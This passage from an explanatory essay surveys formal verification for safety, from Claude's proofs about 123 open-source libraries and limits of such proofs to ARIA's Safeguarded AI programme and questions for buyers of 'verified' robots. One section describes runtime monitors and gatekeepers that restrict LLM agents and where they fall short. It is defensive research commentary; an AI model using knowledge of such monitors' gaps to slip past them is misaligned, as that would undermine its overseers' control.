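In October 2026 such proofs became much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. The proofs total 180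 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times as many as seL4 needed. Lines of proof are a poor measure of difficulty, but at the seL4 team's pace, writing that many would have taken 18,000 person-years.

The researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Each test contains a small program that passes an input to a library, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes this program fail, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so even a fuzzer that runs for years tries practically none of them. A typical compiled program had 18,000 instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including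 a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, or about two per library. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. The proofs don't cover the different machine code that a compiler produces for other kinds of processor, including those in most phones and laptops. They also don't cover an application that calls parts of a library that the fuzz test never uses.

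A program can also exit normally and still produce the wrong output. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy a no-crash specification. To rule this out, the specification has to define the correct output, which takes much more work for most libraries. In one case, Claude did prove such a property, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib complies with the published standard.

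### Bugs next to the proof

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to use fuzzing to break another version of zlib, one with a proof in Lean. According to the excerpt that jmason.ie (2026) published under the same title, 105 million runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is strong independent support for the proof. The runs also exposed two bugs outside what the proof covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run.

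An overflow in the runtime can be as useful to an attacker as one in the verified code. It can also affect many programs, including those with correct proofs.

A proof can also miss bugs in the code if it is about an inaccurate translation of that code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Cherny had a Claude model translate the code of a toolkit for AI agents into Lean, and sometimes into the modelling language TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding more, but they don't think it establishes that the code is correct. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the remaining work being difficult, but their argument is sound. Suppose a payment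 program charges a customer twice if the connection drops halfway. If the AI translates the program as if the connection were reliable, a proof that nobody pays twice will succeed even though the real program still has the bug. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code itself, though they still depend on a model of the processor and of Linux.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds separates four levels, with a substantial gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. AI has made it far easier to connect a specification to an implementation, so the other two gaps are now the main places for mistakes.

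The proof checker checks all 180 million lines of proof, so people don't have to read them. Reading them at one line per second, without a break, would take 5.7 years. Someone still has to judge whether the 239 specifications are the right ones, which would take about six working weeks at an hour each. The models of the processor and operating system also need an audit, since a mistake there could affect every proof at once.

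In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) observes that people used to ask how they could prove something about a program and now ask what they can prove about it. Keles is very optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured just by hearing that a system has passed it, because people use the term for so many different things.

### From code to machines

A proof about code alone doesn't cover physical outcomes, as with the proof about the roof tank's commands. The verification of the Perseverance rover's landing software, for instance, guaranteed only that software bugs would not cause a failure.

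Closed-loop proofs include the machine, but the machines are small and their surroundings are simple. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural-network controllers. In one of its standard problems, a car with a neural cruise control is 79 to 100 metres behind another car, and both are travelling at a little over 30 metres per second when the front car starts to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. The tools have to prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays above a safe distance, defined as 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds.

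Several tools can prove that a car keeps a safe distance behind a braking car for five seconds. The car in front is still travelling at more than 20 metres a second at that point, so the proof ends long before either car has stopped. It also covers only one style of braking, and a real driver in an emergency might brake three or four times as hard. In another standard problem, a simulated quadcopter with 12 variables must settle at a height of about one metre within five seconds. These problems are good for comparing tools, which is the purpose of the competition, but they are too short and too simplified to show that a car or a quadcopter is safe.

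The table compares these results with the aircraft proofs by Katz, Bak and Tran, Teuber and Kong and their colleagues.

| What the proof is about | Assumed surroundings | Horizon | Size | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Working hardware and start-up code | Unlimited | 8,700 lines of C | Timing leaks, mistakes in the programs that run on it |
| Verified parts of the HACMS helicopter | Working hardware | Unlimited | A kernel and some other components | Whether the helicopter flies safely |
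| Perseverance landing software | A working computer | One landing | One spacecraft's landing code | Hardware faults, weather and terrain |
| 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Modelled RISC-V processor and Linux | One run on an input of up to 64 MB | About 18,000 instructions per program | Correct output, other processors, other uses |
| Outputs of the ACAS Xu networks | None | None | 300 units per network | Where the aircraft go |
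| Rounded ACAS Xu system, fast ownship | Intruder flies straight at constant speed | A whole encounter | 45 networks, two aircraft | Turning intruders, the unrounded networks |
| Two networks for vertical advisories | Intruder flies level | Unlimited | Two networks, two aircraft | Intruders that climb or descend |
| ARCH-COMP cruise control | Car in front brakes in one fixed way | 5 seconds | 6 variables | Harder braking, anything later |
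| XV-15 tilt-rotor controller | Random disturbances of known size | Until forward flight | 3 variables | A real aircraft, failure rates below 5% |

The proofs about large systems model little or none of the physical world. Those that do model it have between three and about a dozen variables, and usually include one other vehicle that behaves predictably. Making proofs easier to produce has so far enlarged the first group much more than the second. This is unsurprising, since a processor's manual defines what each instruction does, while roads have no comparable specification.

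### Agents that use language models

Proofs about AI agents that act through software tools face a similar problem, even though everything happens inside computers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on how to specify, verify and restrict what such agents do. None of the approaches is sound, complete, scalable and faithful to what people mean while also leaving the agent useful.

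Automatic translation from ordinary language into formal rules is one weak point, because the resulting rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a hotel might want its agent to refund guests who cancel at least two days before arrival, but the translated rule might permit refunds only for guests who cancel at most two days before. A verifier could still prove that the agent obeys this rule, even though the agent would be refunding the wrong guests.

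Runtime monitoring is the most mature method and the only one that organisations have used in live products, but its guarantees cover only the next step or the next few. In one study of agents handling customer requests that involved transactions, a checker blocked most of the individually unsafe actions, but the tasks still didn't reliably end safely. For instance, an agent might cancel a passenger's old flight and then be blocked from buying the new one. Blocking the purchase may have been correct, but the passenger now has no flight. The survey calls this problem the "verifier tax" and notes that the evidence for it comes mainly from that single study, though two newer benchmarks show the same general pattern.

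### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024, was meant to produce the missing results for the physical world. The agency has committed £59 million to it. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy, supply chains and clinical trials.

The programme's aim was partly political. By Ammann's account, it would show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's output against a formal model before anybody uses it. A grid operator, for example, would receive a verified plan for the grid and would not need to chat with the AI directly.

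In November 2025, ARIA announced that it was dropping the machine-learning part of the programme and moving the £18 million earmarked for it into the tools. It then cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned the applications part towards cybersecurity. Projects from the first round could continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

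ARIA gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had advanced faster than it projected, and developers were openly releasing powerful models with dangerous uses, which the original plan had assumed they might not do. The second was that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity was the most urgent place to start because AI was getting better at attacking software.

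The 2024 hypothesis remains largely untested because the cancelled round was the part of the programme that would have tested the approach most directly. Neither reason for the cancellation was that the physical applications had failed.

Physical systems remain a later goal in the May 2026 thesis. Ammann wants to progress from ordinary software to distributed systems, then to code verified together with its hardware, and eventually to control systems in energy, transport and medical devices. For now, ARIA is spending £22 million, more than a third of the programme's total, on eight cybersecurity projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, and are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. ARIA also lists active theory projects relevant to physical systems, including Giacobbe's on supermartingale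 certificates for temporal logic and Abate's on certifying AI agents. Other theory projects have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on a learning theory for AI safety.

ARIA describes SAILS, which works on the supply of medicines, in more detail than any other physical project. The SAILS team, led by two executives of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply chains and picked the most promising uses for verified AI. It is now building and testing these uses with companies.

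This is useful groundwork, but not yet a guarantee. A guarantee might be that the probability of a hospital running out of a given drug within 90 days is below 0.1%, as long as no more than two suppliers fail at once and demand stays within a specified range. ARIA's account of SAILS includes no such result. Its programme overview also lists energy grid balancing and clinical trial design as possible demonstrations, but reports no verified system in either. Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

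### Is there a convincing demonstration?

Critics can fairly object that guaranteed safe AI has never been convincingly demonstrated. Advocates often cite bridges or verified kernels, but a bridge's durability is not evidence that the whole method works. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the proposals go far beyond what structural engineers do, because they add a formal safety specification and expect very strong proofs from it.

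In a reply to that critique, Omohundro cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs, and he predicted that this would "open the floodgates" of safety applications. AI did become that good at proofs, and many safety applications have followed for software, but not for physical systems.

One explanation is that proofs were never the main obstacle there. The proof for the rounded ACAS Xu system supports this, since it ran quickly and is narrow mostly because it assumes the intruder flies straight. Computing power is a limit in other cases, such as the XV-15. It may also be too early to tell, since very cheap proofs are only months old and ARIA has funded other work. The first explanation seems the strongest, because better provers don't help establish how other pilots fly.

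Ammann's own hope is for "concrete, deployed, quantitatively guaranteed systems" that change what people believe is possible. To count as a convincing demonstration of the full approach, a system should meet five conditions:

1. An AI system controls a physical process that people depend on, such as part of a power grid.
2. The specification is about outcomes, such as blackouts, and sets a limit that the people affected would accept.
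3. The developers publish the world model, with evidence that its limits on weather, equipment and people are true.
4. The proof covers the controller and its surroundings together, for as long as the system runs or until a scheduled renewal.
5. The system does its job at least as well as a conventional controller, and outsiders have had a real chance to break it.

None of the results in the table meets all five criteria. The HACMS helicopter was real and outsiders attacked it, but the proofs were about software security and no AI flew it. The XV-15 result has a learned controller and a bound on the probability of failure, but only in simulation. Anthropic's proofs cover widely used libraries but involve no physical process. VeriPhy, which carried a safety proof down to a robot's machine code, comes closest in form. It combines a model of motion, monitors, a fallback and real hardware, but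 the robot was small and nobody depended on it.

The objection is therefore right about the present, but it doesn't rule out a future demonstration. A modest one looks feasible, for example with robots in a fenced warehouse. Running the robots couldn't by itself confirm a very low bound on risk. If the proved risk of injury is one in a million per robot per day, 1,000 robots would need to run for more than eight years without an injury to support that figure at 95% confidence. Running them could reveal a bad model much sooner, though, because a monitor can detect weak brakes or slippery floors long before anyone gets hurt.

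### Questions to ask about a claim of verified safety

Suppose a company advertises a hospital delivery robot as "formally verified safe". A buyer could ask:

1. **What is the proof about?** If it covers only the route-planning code, it doesn't cover what happens when a wheel sticks.
2. **What counts as harm?** A robot that never touches anybody may still block a fire door.
3. **What can people and equipment do in the model?** If patients in the model never walk faster than 1 metre a second, the proof doesn't cover a child who runs.
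4. **What is the evidence for those limits, and how old is it?** A brake test on a dry floor is little help on one that somebody has just mopped.
5. **How long does the guarantee last, and where must the robot start?** A proof for one trip from a charging station may not cover a robot that restarts in a crowded corridor.
6. **If the guarantee is a probability, what is it a probability of?** A risk of one in a million per trip sounds tiny, but at 100 trips a day it comes to about 3.6% a year.
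7. **Which parts does the proof take for granted?** They might include the compiler, the runtime and the camera software that recognises people.
8. **Is this the version in the proof?** Ammann notes that a buyer who didn't do the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof belongs to the system on sale and not to another one.
9. **What happens when the robot leaves its model?** Stopping is usually safe in a corridor, but not in a lift doorway during an evacuation.
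10. **Could a useless robot pass?** If one that never leaves its charging station meets the same specification, the buyer also needs evidence that this one delivers the medicine.
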